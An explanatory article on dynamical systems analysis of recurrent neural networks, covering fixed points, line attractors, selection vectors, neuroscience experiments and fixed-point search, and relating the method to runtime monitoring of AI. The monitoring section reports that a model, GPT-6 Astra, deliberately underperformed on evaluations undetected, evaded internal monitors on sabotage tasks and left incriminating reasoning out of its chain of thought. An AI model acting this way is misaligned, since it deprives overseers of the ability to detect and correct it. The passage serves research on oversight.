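# Dynamical systems analysis of recurrent neural networks, and its use for monitoring AI systems as they run

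## Recurrent networks, dynamical systems and runtime monitoring

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence, such as the words of a text, one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. One rule turns each state into the next, so the network is a dynamical system, and the mathematical tools developed for pendulums and planetary orbits apply to it. Neuroscientists adopted these tools to explain how populations of neurons compute, and machine-learning researchers later used them to analyze trained networks that classify text. A newer question is whether the same tools could help people monitor the internal activity of a large AI model while it runs.

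The rule has the form

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

where h(t) is the hidden state at step t, x(t) is the input at that step, and F is the function that training has shaped. In the simplest networks F multiplies the state and the input by matrices of weights, adds the results, and passes each entry through tanh, an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1.

In their survey of neural computation, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) define a state as the variables that, together with the present input, determine the future without the full history. When a recurrent network reads a review, anything it retains from the first word must therefore be in its hidden state by the time the last word arrives. A feedforward network has no state in this sense, because it maps each input to an output and keeps nothing.

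The state space is the set of all possible hidden states. A network with 500 units has a 500-dimensional state space. Each hidden state is a point in this space, and the path the state takes as the network runs is a trajectory.

### A one-unit network that stores a bit

Take a network with a single unit, no input, and the rule

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)).

Its state space is a line. If the unit starts at 0.1, the rule yields 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94, and then values that settle at about 0.957. If it starts at −0.1, the rule yields the same numbers with a minus sign. If it starts at exactly 0, it stays there, since tanh(0) is 0.

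The three resting places, 0 and about ±0.957, are fixed points, meaning states that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. They are the solutions of h = tanh(2h). The slope of the rule at a fixed point determines whether the point is stable. If the state is displaced from a fixed point by a small amount d, the displacement one step later is roughly the slope times d. For this rule, the slope at a fixed point is 2(1 − h²). At 0 the slope is 2, so a small error roughly doubles at each step and the state moves away, which makes the point unstable. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17, so an error of 0.05 shrinks to about 0.008 after one step and 0.001 after two, which makes these points stable. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024), a study of how recurrent networks learn formal languages, states that when a rule of the form tanh(wx + b) has three fixed points,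 the middle one is unstable and the outer two are stable.

The two outer points are attractors, states to which nearby trajectories converge. Every positive starting value leads to the upper one and every negative value to the lower one, so the unit stores one bit, the sign of its starting value. It soon loses any other information about that value. Starting values of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, become practically indistinguishable within about ten steps.

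Setting the stored bit requires an input x(t), so the update becomes h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t)). Suppose the unit rests at −0.957. A one-step pulse of size 1 raises the state to −0.72, which is still negative, so the state returns to −0.957. A one-step pulse of size 3 raises it to about 0.80, which is above zero, so the state then climbs to 0.957 and stays there after the pulse ends.

Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, used this effect to build a practical network. Their cell replaces the fixed multiplier 2 with an adjustable gain between 0 and 2, and they prove that the cell has one stable state for gains up to 1 and two stable states above that. They then trained networks to reproduce the first number of a noisy sequence after 600 steps. The two most common recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, did about as badly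 as guessing, with a mean squared error near 1. Networks of bistable cells reduced the error to 0.16, or to 0.0005 when the gain of each cell also depended on the other cells. These are averages over only three training runs on a toy task, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Fixed points move when the input changes. With x held at 0.3, the unit still has three. When x rises past about 0.53, the lower two merge and disappear, leaving only the upper one, so a weak input above that threshold flips the bit if it lasts long enough. At x = 0.54 there is no fixed point near −0.7, but a state there moves by less than 0.004 per step and takes dozens of steps to leave the region. This is a slow point, a state that the rule changes so little that it acts as a fixed point for the length of the task. Slow points matter as much as exact fixed points in trained networks because tasks last a finite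 time.

Because of this dependence, analysts usually hold the input constant before they look for fixed points. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) set it to zero and study h(t+1) = F(h(t), 0). A system like this, whose rule stays the same from step to step with no changing input, is called autonomous. Real text does not consist of zero input, so researchers have to check in each study whether the constant-input analysis describes the working network.

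### Many units: the Jacobian and its modes

Two unconnected copies of the unit have a two-dimensional state space with nine fixed points, because each coordinate can be 0, 0.957 or −0.957. The four corners, where both coordinates are nonzero, attract nearby states from every direction, so the pair can store two bits. The origin repels in every direction. The other four points, such as (0, 0.957), are saddle points, which attract along one axis and repel along the other. Each saddle point lies on the boundary between the regions that lead to two different corners, so a tiny push there determines which corner the state settles at.

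In a trained network the units influence each other, and a single slope no longer describes what happens near a fixed point. Its replacement is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative ∂F_i/∂h_j: how much a small change in unit j alters unit i one step later. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, use it to replace the full rule near a fixed point h* by a linear one:

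Δh(t) ≈ J_rec Δh(t−1) + J_inp x(t)

Here Δh is the displacement from h*, and J_rec and J_inp hold the derivatives with respect to the state and the input. (The time labels differ trivially from the rule above, because x(t) is now the input that produces the state h(t).) This replacement is called linearization, and it is useful because the effects of different inputs add up. An input x contributes J_rec^k J_inp x to the displacement k steps after it enters, whatever else the network has read in the meantime.

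Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes both its direction and its length. Vectors along certain directions, called eigenvectors, only stretch or shrink, by a factor called the eigenvalue λ. Each of these directions, with its own rate of growth or decay, is a mode. *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics* (Pollock, 2020), a tutorial for beginners, describes motion near a fixed point as a combination of growth and decay along these directions. For the two unconnected units, the modes are the axes, and the saddle at (0, 0.957) has eigenvalues of 2 and 0.17. Connections tilt the modes, so one mode in a trained network typically involves many units, which is a good part of why examining single units explains so little.

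After k steps a mode has multiplied its share of the displacement by λ^k. It decays if the magnitude |λ| is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A handier number is the time constant,

1 / |ln|λ||,

which is the number of steps a decaying mode needs to fall to about 37% of its starting size. For λ = 0.17 that comes to roughly half a step. For λ = 0.99 it is about 100 steps. If each step is a word, that is the difference between a trace that fades before the next word and one that lasts for a long paragraph. A mode with λ equal to 1 would not fade at all. Where a whole line of fixed or slow points runs along such a direction, the state can rest anywhere on the line, and the network can store a continuous quantity instead of a bit. This arrangement is a line attractor.

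Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, in which case the state spirals toward or away from the fixed point. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (2026) gives the frequency of rotation as the eigenvalue's angle in radians divided by 2π, times the number of steps per second. If the angle is 36 degrees, the state goes around the fixed point once every ten steps.

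All of this holds only near the point of linearization. Linearizing the one-unit network at 0 gives a rule that doubles the state at each step, producing 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and so on without limit. The actual sequence is 0.1, 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85. The linear rule is close for two steps but far off by the fourth, and it does not show the attractor at 0.957.

### Discrete and continuous time

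Everything so far moved in steps. Neuroscientists more often write the rule as a differential equation, in which the state changes smoothly. Zhu and Rosenbaum (2023), in *Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model*, set the two forms next to each other. The continuous version is

τ dh/dt = −h + f(Wh + x)

with W the matrix of connection weights, f a function such as tanh, and τ a constant that sets the pace. The discrete version, h(t+1) = f(Wh(t) + x(t)), is the usual one in machine learning. For a constant input the two have exactly the same fixed points, but the tests for stability differ. A fixed point of the continuous system is stable when every eigenvalue of its Jacobian has a negative real part, whereas the discrete system needs every eigenvalue to have a magnitude below 1. An eigenvalue of 0.5 therefore means decay in one kind of network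 and growth in the other, which is an easy way to misread a paper from the neighbouring field.

Zhu and Rosenbaum note that stability in the discrete system implies stability in the continuous one, but not the reverse. Changing the sign in the example, to h(t+1) = tanh(−2h(t)), shows why. Zero is the only fixed point. In continuous time the state converges to it, but in discrete time each step overshoots, and the state ends up alternating between 0.957 and −0.957. That two-state cycle is also an attractor, and a search for stable fixed points would miss it.

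### How to draw a 500-dimensional path

Researchers cannot directly plot a trajectory in 500 dimensions, so they usually reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis. They run the network on many inputs, collect all the hidden states it visits, and find the direction along which these states spread the most. This direction is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Plotting each state by its coordinates along the first two or three components preserves as much of the spread as any linear projection to that number of dimensions can.

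How much it loses depends on the network. If a hundred copies of the bistable unit all stored the same bit, their resting states would lie on a line through a hundred-dimensional space, and one component would capture everything. Trained networks come surprisingly close to this. In an LSTM that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews, the first two or three components accounted for about 90% of the variance of the hidden states. But variance measures how far the state moves in a direction, and a small movement can still have a large effect on the output.

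### Runtime monitors and the reading of internal states

A runtime monitor is a check that runs while a model is in use and can raise an alarm before the output is complete. A monitor for the one-unit network would be trivial to build: it would read h at every step and raise an alarm when the sign changes. It would fire as soon as the bit flips, even if the bit didn't affect the unit's visible behaviour until much later. But its designer would first have to know that the sign carries the information and what the bit stands for.

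The main alternative today needs no such work because it monitors text. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, produce a record called a chain of thought, which a second automated system can scan for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why this works. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes. Long chains of reasoning therefore have to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory, much as the hidden state does in a recurrent network.

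Korbak and about forty co-authors from rival laboratories and outside institutes list gaps in the argument. Only some of the relevant reasoning has to appear in the text, and the incriminating part may be left out. Some harmful actions may need little reasoning. They also call access to the reasoning fragile. Heavier reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could let the text drift away from readable language. Training that grades the reasoning directly could make it look good but be less informative. New architectures could carry out long reasoning in internal vectors, with no text at all.

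Some of that weakening has since appeared in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

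OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text. Yet adversarial instructions do not seem to be the only cause of the decline in monitorability. The system card, in a passage reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports decreases on the company's standard monitorability evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's phrase "a substantial decrease", which a developer has little reason to exaggerate about its own flagship model.

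Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reports that Astra passes some of its computation repeatedly through the same layers without writing text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company limited this to keep the reasoning legible. He also expects that monitoring may get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI concludes that the field needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

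In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on how neural networks work internally, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring a model's internal activations. They argue that tests of inputs and outputs may miss a model that deceives users or deliberately underperforms, whereas a system that reads activations could run passively during deployment, much as content moderation does now. They think even shallow descriptions of the activations could be useful. For example, it may be hard to distinguish a signal that causes deception from one that merely accompanies the recognition of deception in a text, but a monitor that flags both would still catch the first. Such a monitor would also raise false alarms, for instance when someone asks the model to summarize a spy novel, though the review does not dwell on this drawback here.

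They also describe a more ambitious version, mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an action when the model produces it through an unusual internal process, even if nobody can interpret that process. This would require confidence about what counts as a single mechanism inside a network, and Sharkey and colleagues say current methods do not identify active mechanisms.

Dynamical systems analysis seems well suited to runtime monitoring, since it describes mechanisms by how a network's state changes over time, which is what a monitor would track. The simplest existing monitors use probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, and many of them classify a state by its position in activation space. An analysis of the dynamics would add where the state is heading and how long it will stay there. Whether that helps in practice depends on how much the method explains about networks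 built by training rather than by a designer, and on whether any of it could run fast and reliably enough while a large model generates text. Pollock gives a reason to start with what the method explains, since a search for fixed points may well find some in a network that doesn't use them.

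## Where the approach came from in neuroscience

Neuroscientists long explained the brain one neuron at a time. For example, they would show an animal a bar of light at different angles and describe how a neuron's firing rate changed with the angle. This method works well in sensory areas but badly in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that contributes to planning and decisions. A single neuron there may respond simultaneously to what the animal sees, the rule it is following and what it is about to do.

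The activity of whole populations of neurons turned out to be more orderly than that of single neurons. If each neuron's firing rate is one coordinate, the population's activity traces a trajectory through state space as the animal performs a task. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020) review the research that grew out of this view in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*. They report that in many brain areas, ten or twenty dimensions can describe the activity of a hundred neurons with a loss of perhaps 5% of the variance. They treat the population as a dynamical system in continuous time, in which a rule representing the circuit's wiring and biophysics determines how the activity changes. Input from outside the circuit can supply evidence, or it can change the circuit's operating regime so that the circuit handles the same evidence differently.

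### Attractors before trained networks

The theory came before most of the recordings. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a memory made of on-off units with symmetric connections, meaning that any two units influence each other equally. He assigned an energy to every state and showed that updating a unit could never raise it, so the network always settled into a resting state. He could make chosen patterns into resting states by setting the connections. A network started from a damaged copy of a stored pattern would usually recover the original. The one-unit network that stores a bit works on the same principle, with two resting states.

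Memories in Hopfield's model are separate points, which suit separate items such as faces better than a continuous quantity such as the direction of gaze. The brain moves the eyes with brief velocity signals, yet the eyes stay where they land, so some circuit has to add up the signals and hold the total. In 1996 Sebastian Seung proposed that this circuit is a line attractor, with one fixed point for each eye position. A line attractor needs precise wiring, because if the eigenvalue along the line is even slightly below 1, the stored position fades and the eyes drift back to the centre.

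Hopfield and Seung designed the connections in their networks, but in 2009 David Sussillo and Larry Abbott showed how to train a network that starts out chaotic, with random connections that amplify tiny differences between states. Their procedure corrected the output weights while the network ran, keeping the error small from the beginning, until the network produced the required patterns by itself. This gave neuroscientists networks that could do complicated things through mechanisms nobody had designed, which is why Sussillo and Omri Barak later developed a way to find the networks' fixed points.

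Evidence from animals lagged behind the theory. Barak and Tsodyks (2007) described attractors as the presumed basis of working memory in *Persistent Activity in Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses*. Balaguer-Ballester, Lapish and colleagues (2011) still called the direct experimental support sparse in *Attracting Dynamics of Frontal Cortex Ensembles during Memory-Guided Decision-Making*.

### The motion and colour experiment

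Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, combined neural recordings, trained recurrent networks and fixed-point analysis to study how a brain uses one piece of information while ignoring another. They trained two macaques, A and F, to watch a cloud of coloured dots for three quarters of a second. On each trial, the coherent motion was mostly left or mostly right, and the dots were mostly red or mostly green. The strength of both signals varied at random. The shape and colour of a central mark indicated whether to judge motion or colour, so the same dots could require opposite answers. The monkeys answered by moving their eyes to one of two targets. Over roughly 287,000 trials they did this well, and the irrelevant feature had only a weak effect on their choices.

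Mante and colleagues recorded from 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-units (signals that combine several neighbouring cells) in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. Most of these recordings came from different sessions, so they built a composite "population" by stacking each unit's average response to each type of trial into one long vector. They kept the first 12 principal components and used regression to find the directions in which activity varied with the choice, the motion, the colour and the context. The shape of the resulting trajectories was not noise, since trajectories computed from one half of the trials explained 94% of the variance in those from the other half.

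While the dots were visible, the state moved gradually along the choice axis toward the eventual answer. It also moved away from that axis along the motion and colour axes, and it moved farther when the evidence was stronger. These deviations had subsided by the time the dots vanished, but the position along the choice axis remained. So the population represented both the current evidence and a running total.

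The leading explanation of selective attention at the time was that the brain filters out irrelevant signals in sensory areas, before they reach the prefrontal cortex. The recordings from monkey A didn't fit this explanation, because motion pushed the state along the motion axis even when only colour was relevant. Strong irrelevant motion moved the state further than relevant motion of medium strength, although the irrelevant motion barely affected the monkey's choices and the relevant motion affected them a great deal. The axes also kept their directions when the context changed, which was evidence against the idea that the brain rotates the motion axis into line with the choice axis whenever motion is relevant.

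Monkey F gave the same result for motion. Its colour signal was hard to separate from its choice, so Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject early filtering of colour. Their evidence against early filtering came from motion in two animals and colour in one.

To find a mechanism that could produce such trajectories, they trained a recurrent network on an analogous task. Every unit received a noisy motion signal, a noisy colour signal and the context, and the network only had to output +1 or −1 to match the relevant evidence. The trained network ignored the irrelevant signal completely, and its trajectories shared the main features of the monkeys'. The one visible difference was that the bulges in the network's trajectories lasted as long as the input did, while those in the monkeys' faded earlier.

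With the sensory inputs switched off, the network had one row of fixed points when the task was to judge motion and a different row when it was to judge colour. Each row had an attractor at either end, one for each choice. At each point along a row, one mode barely decayed and all the others decayed fast, so each row was an approximate line attractor. The line attractors explain how the network accumulates evidence, but they do not by themselves explain how it selects evidence, because in both contexts pulses of motion and of colour each moved the state substantially along the direction of the line.

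### The selection vector

A network of two units can show the mechanism. Let motion push the first unit and colour the second. In the motion context, after the input stops, the rule is

h₁(t+1) = h₁(t)

h₂(t+1) = ½h₁(t) + ½h₂(t).

The first unit keeps its value, and the second moves halfway toward that value at each step. Every state in which the two values are equal is a fixed point. These fixed points form a line attractor, and the shared value gives the position along it.

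Suppose the state rests at (0, 0) and a pulse of evidence, weak for motion and strong for colour, moves it to (0.3, 0.8). The state then moves to (0.3, 0.55), then (0.3, 0.425), and ends up at (0.3, 0.3). It has moved 0.3 along the line, and the colour evidence has had no lasting effect. In the colour context the two units swap roles, and the state ends up at (0.8, 0.8) after the same pulse.

A single formula covers both cases. The distance the state finally moves is

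s · i = s₁i₁ + s₂i₂

where i is the input and s is the selection vector. With s = (1, 0), an input of (0.3, 0.8) gives 0.3. With s = (0, 1), it gives 0.8. If the colour evidence were −0.8 instead, the state would end at 0.3 in one context and at −0.8 in the other, which amounts to opposite choices about the same dots.

The selection vector comes from the Jacobian. In the motion context, J has the rows (1, 0) and (½, ½). Its ordinary eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, the vector r that satisfies Jr = r, is (1, 1), and this is the direction of the line. A matrix also has left eigenvectors, which multiply it from the other side. The one with eigenvalue 1 satisfies sJ = s, and here it is (1, 0). Since multiplying s by J changes nothing, the quantity s · h stays the same from step to step while the rest of the displacement decays. What survives is s · i, measured along r. (This assumes that s is scaled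 so that s · r = 1.)

The trained network's two lines ran in nearly the same direction, but its selection vector aligned with the motion input in one context and with the colour input in the other. This was possible because J was not symmetric. If J were symmetric, r and s would point the same way, and the context could not change what the network selects without also turning the line.

With this mechanism, an input's immediate effect can differ from its final effect. If the two-unit network receives a pulse of colour alone, (0, 0.8), the nearest point on the line is (0.4, 0.4) in either context, so in a snapshot taken at that moment, colour would seem to count equally in both. The state then slides back to 0 if motion is relevant and on to 0.8 if colour is. Mante and colleagues found this pattern when they gave their trained network pulses of one millisecond. After each pulse, the network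 undid the movement along the line if the pulse was irrelevant and increased it if the pulse was relevant.

### Several mechanisms fit the same recordings

The effect of a pulse depends on the product s · i, so it can change when either the selection vector s or the input i changes. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), a team that included Mante and Sussillo, worked out that if the line keeps its direction, a network can solve the task by changing the selection vector, the input along the line, the input at right angles to the line, or any mixture of these.

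The two-unit network shows why the two mechanisms are hard to tell apart. Suppose s stays at (1, 0) in both contexts, while colour arrives as (0, 0.8) when it is irrelevant and as (0.8, 0) when it is relevant. The difference between these inputs is at right angles to the line, so in both contexts the pulse first takes the state level with 0.4 on the line. The state then relaxes to 0 when colour is irrelevant and to 0.8 when it is relevant. Changing the selection vector produced the same numbers, but here the recurrent rule stays the same. A researcher who observes only the position along the choice axis therefore cannot distinguish the two mechanisms.

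The 2013 method also could not detect a change of input between contexts. Its linearization described each unit by its total input before the nonlinearity, where an external signal is added in the same direction whatever the context. Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis on firing rates, where the context can alter how strongly a unit responds to the same signal. They trained 1,000 networks, and most still relied largely on a change of selection vector, as Mante and colleagues had found. But they then constructed networks that used the other mechanisms, and these performed the task equally well and produced average trajectories that looked like the monkeys'. The recordings therefore did not justify favoring the solution that training usually produced.

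The team then trained rats on a version of the task with sounds. On each trial, a rat heard a 1.3-second series of short tones, each high or low and on the left or the right, and had to judge either pitch or location. Because the tones came at random but known times, the researchers could estimate the effect of a single tone on the neural state. They recorded 3,495 neurons from seven rats and measured how quickly this effect came to differ between the pitch and location contexts. The speed varied from rat to rat, and even between pitch and location in the same rat.

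This variation allowed a test of the theory. If relevance takes time to affect the neural state, a tone just before the decision should influence the choice about equally whether it is relevant or not. The neural and behavioural measures were correlated as the theory predicted (r = −0.73, negative because one curve should mirror the other in time). Seven rats is a small sample, but the analysis used different tones for the two measures, so the method didn't guarantee a correlation. The result supports the idea that the animal decides by reading out a line attractor. As the team acknowledges, it doesn't distinguish a change of selection vector from a slow-acting change of input.

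Monkey data have the same ambiguity. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear models to prefrontal responses. A model whose recurrent dynamics changed with context performed as well as one whose inputs changed subtly with context.

Researchers also disagree about the observation that prompted this work. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information in the prefrontal cortex. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) reanalyzed the 2013 recordings and concluded that the irrelevant signal is substantially suppressed. They fitted a circuit of eight nodes representing the contexts,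 sensory signals and choices. Unlike the axes of a regression, the nodes act on one another, and the circuit has to perform the task itself. In the fits to both monkeys, the context nodes inhibited the irrelevant sensory nodes.

A signal can be both strong and suppressed in the same recordings, because motion may be easy to read along one direction in state space and nearly absent along another. Langdon and Engel tested which direction mattered in a trained network of 50 units. Pushing the activity along the direction from which a decoder best read the motion hardly changed the network's choices, while pushing it along the direction from the small circuit did shift them. The same problem arises with probes on language models, which also find directions that predict something well but that the model may not use.

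The suppression account is less secure for the brain. The small circuit captured only 11% and 7% of the total variance in the two monkeys, and the recordings had finished long before, so nobody could test the account by perturbing the neural activity. The error trials offer some support, because the irrelevant signal was less suppressed when the monkeys chose wrongly. The disagreement between the suppression and selection-vector accounts may also be smaller than it looks. Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks and found suppression throughout, but they also found the selection vector, which they regard as a local, linear description of the inhibition.

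The selection may also happen in more than one place. *Task-dependent recurrent dynamics in visual cortex* reports that attractor dynamics in the higher visual cortex of macaques change with the task, well before signals reach the prefrontal cortex.

### What a trained network can prove about a brain

Vyas and colleagues argue that trained networks are more practical to study than brain circuits. A brain circuit is expensive to record and slow to experiment on, and nobody knows its equations, whereas a trained network runs quickly and its equations are fully known. Researchers can use such a network to prove that a mechanism is sufficient. The trained network from 2013 received both signals at full strength and ignored one of them without a gate, though until then one could argue that a circuit would need some sort of gate to do this. Researchers can also use trained networks to find mechanisms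 that people hadn't considered for the problem, such as a selection vector that changes with context.

Similar behaviour and similar average trajectories are weak evidence that the brain and a network use the same mechanism, since Pagan's constructed networks met both conditions with different mechanisms. It may also be unclear whether the recorded brain area has an attractor at all. Neurons whose activity rises and then persists may belong to a line attractor or may be relaying a slow signal from another part of the brain, and recordings alone usually can't distinguish the two. Perturbing the activity can provide further evidence, because the effect of a push away from an attractor should decay, while the effect of a push along a line attractor should last.

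### Pushing real neurons

Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2019 on mice that had to remember, for a short delay, whether to lick left or right. During the delay, activity in part of the motor cortex moved toward one of two endpoints, one for each direction. The researchers briefly disturbed this activity using optogenetics, a technique that uses light to control neurons genetically modified to respond to it. The activity usually returned to the endpoint it had been heading for. Occasionally it went to the other one, and the mouse then tended to lick in the wrong direction. Two separate attractors with a boundary between them would produce both results.

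A line attractor is harder to test, because the experimenter has to push activity along the line as well as off it. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, did both in the mouse hypothalamus, a deep brain region where certain neurons are active during aggression. A mouse can't fight with its head clamped under a microscope, but many of the same neurons also respond when it watches other mice fight, so the team imaged them in nine head-clamped mice that were watching fights. They fitted a dynamical model to the recordings and found a slow dimension that looked like a line attractor and a fast dimension at right angles to it.

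They then removed the fighting mice, picked the five neurons that contributed most to the slow dimension, and stimulated them with two-second pulses of light, with 20 seconds between pulses. In eight mice, each of the first three pulses raised activity along the slow dimension, and the activity did not fall back to its starting level between pulses. It levelled off after the third pulse, so the line has an end. In seven mice, stimulating five neurons of the fast dimension moved the state off the line, but it soon returned to about where it had been.

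In the most convincing experiment, the researchers combined the two, first moving the state up the line and then pushing it sideways. If the population had a single resting state, it should have returned to baseline. Instead, it returned to the position it held just before the push, so several points along the line are attractors, as the theory requires. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons outside both groups did not move the state along either dimension.

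The accumulation also appeared in slow-dimension neurons that the light had not targeted, which suggests that connections between the cells contribute, not just a slow process inside each stimulated cell. Activity decayed more slowly in mice where these neurons influenced each other more strongly, and the strength of that influence accounted for 87% of the variation in decay times across the eight animals. Line attractors in real brains do leak, as Seung's precision problem would suggest. The time constants were roughly 50 to 200 seconds, so between two-thirds and nine-tenths of a displacement along the line would remain after a 20-second gap.

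Vinograd and colleagues saw no overt change in the clamped mice's behaviour when they stimulated either group. Their evidence that position on this line matters for aggression is still correlational. In earlier work on freely moving mice, their laboratory found that animals with a more stable line attractor were more aggressive.

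## Finding fixed points and slow points in a trained network

A network's fixed points are hard to find, even for researchers who trained it themselves and have all its equations. In a network of 1,000 units, the fixed points are the solutions of 1,000 coupled nonlinear equations, and nobody knows in advance how many solutions exist or where to look. Researchers usually use the numerical search described in Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* (2013), or a method derived from it.

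### Why running the network is not enough

Running the network with its input held constant finds attracting fixed points, unless the network ends up in a cycle or in chaos. Running the equations backward in time reverses every motion, so it finds the fixed points that repel in all directions. Neither method finds saddle points, because a saddle has at least one direction that leads away from it whether time runs forward or backward. Even a tiny rounding error along that direction grows until the state has moved away from the saddle.

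Finding saddles is important because, in a network that switches between memories or decisions, they mark where a small difference in the state determines the outcome.

### Minimizing the speed

Sussillo and Barak write the network's rule in continuous time as

ẋ = F(x)

where x is the state, which earlier formulas called h, and F(x) is its velocity. (Earlier, F stood for the next state. In a network that moves in steps, the counterpart of the velocity is the change from one step to the next.) They then define

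q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed, the same expression as the kinetic energy of an object with a mass of one.

The quantity q is zero at every fixed point, whether the point attracts or repels, and positive everywhere else. A small displacement δ from a fixed point produces a velocity of about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, so q is about ½|Jδ|², which is never negative whatever the signs of J's eigenvalues. A saddle of the dynamics is therefore a minimum of q, and an optimizer that minimizes q can converge to it.

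For example, if the one-unit network that stores a bit starts at 0.1 and runs normally, it moves away from the unstable point at 0 and ends at 0.957. Moving downhill on q from 0.1 leads to 0 instead.

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it visits.
2. Pick some of these states at random as starting points.
3. From each one, minimize q with a standard optimizer while the input stays constant.
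4. Keep the end point if q is below a chosen tolerance.
5. Merge end points that differ only by numerical error.
6. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and find its eigenvalues.

The choice of starting points matters because q usually has many local minima, and an optimizer ends in one near where it began. Starting from states the network has visited focuses the search on the region the network uses, but the search can miss fixed points elsewhere. No number of restarts guarantees that every fixed point has been found.

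The tolerance depends on whether the goal is to find fixed points or slow points. For two of their three networks, Sussillo and Barak set the optimizer's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰, which corresponds to a speed of about 10⁻¹⁵, close to the precision limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. To find slow points, they instead stopped each search as soon as q fell below a looser cutoff.

### A system small enough to check by hand

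Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with two variables:

ẋ₁ = (1 − x₁²)x₂

ẋ₂ = x₁/2 − x₂

The first velocity is zero when x₁ is 1 or −1, or when x₂ is 0. The second is zero when x₂ = x₁/2. Both are zero at three points: (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½).

The Jacobian has the rows (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (½, −1). At the origin, these become (0, 1) and (½, −1). The eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − ½ = 0, so they are approximately 0.37 and −1.37. In continuous time, a positive eigenvalue means growth and a negative one means decay, so the origin is a saddle. At each of the other two points, the rows are (−1, 0) and (½, −1). Both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are attractors.

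If the system starts at (0.3, −0.3) and runs normally, its state heads toward the saddle, passes within about 0.15 of it, then turns away and ends at the attractor (1, ½). An observer who saw only such trajectories might guess that a saddle lies nearby but could not say where. Minimizing q from the same starting point leads to the saddle itself.

### Slow points and ghosts

Linearization can work around a slow point as well as a fixed point. The linear part of the velocity must outweigh both the velocity at the chosen point and the curvature that the linear approximation leaves out. At a fixed point the velocity is zero, so the approximation always holds in a small enough neighbourhood. Around a slow point, a displacement must be large enough for the linear part to outweigh the velocity at that point, but small enough for the curvature not to matter. The approximation therefore holds in a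 ring-shaped region around the point, and the hole in the ring is smaller for slower points.

Sussillo and Barak's second example shows how a slow point can shape the motion when no fixed point exists:

ẋ₁ = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂

When a is −0.3, the system has an attractor near (1.05, 1.05) and a saddle near (−0.05, −0.05). As a rises, the two move toward each other. They merge at (½, ½) when a reaches 0, and neither exists for a > 0. But q still has a local minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), where the velocity is −a/2 in both coordinates. Sussillo and Barak call this minimum the ghost of a fixed point.

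The Jacobian at the ghost has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Its eigenvalues are 0, along (1, 1), and −2, along (1, −1). (The paper prints the second as −√2, but the eigenvalues must add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is −2.) Trajectories from a wide area therefore collapse quickly onto a common path and then drift slowly along it. The time they take to pass the ghost grows roughly as 1/√a, so when a is tiny the state can stay near it for a whole task.

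The slow point near −0.7 in the one-unit network was also a ghost. The Jacobian has an eigenvalue of 0 at every ghost, whatever the size of the network. This is because the slope of q is zero at any dip, and where the velocity is not zero, that can happen only if the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of 0. At a ghost there is therefore always a direction along which the linear rule neither pulls the state back nor pushes it away.

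Turning a very slow point into an exact fixed point during training often does little to improve performance. Sussillo and Barak point out that few realistic tasks require infinite memory or precision, and noise may make the two kinds of point indistinguishable.

### A network that stores three bits

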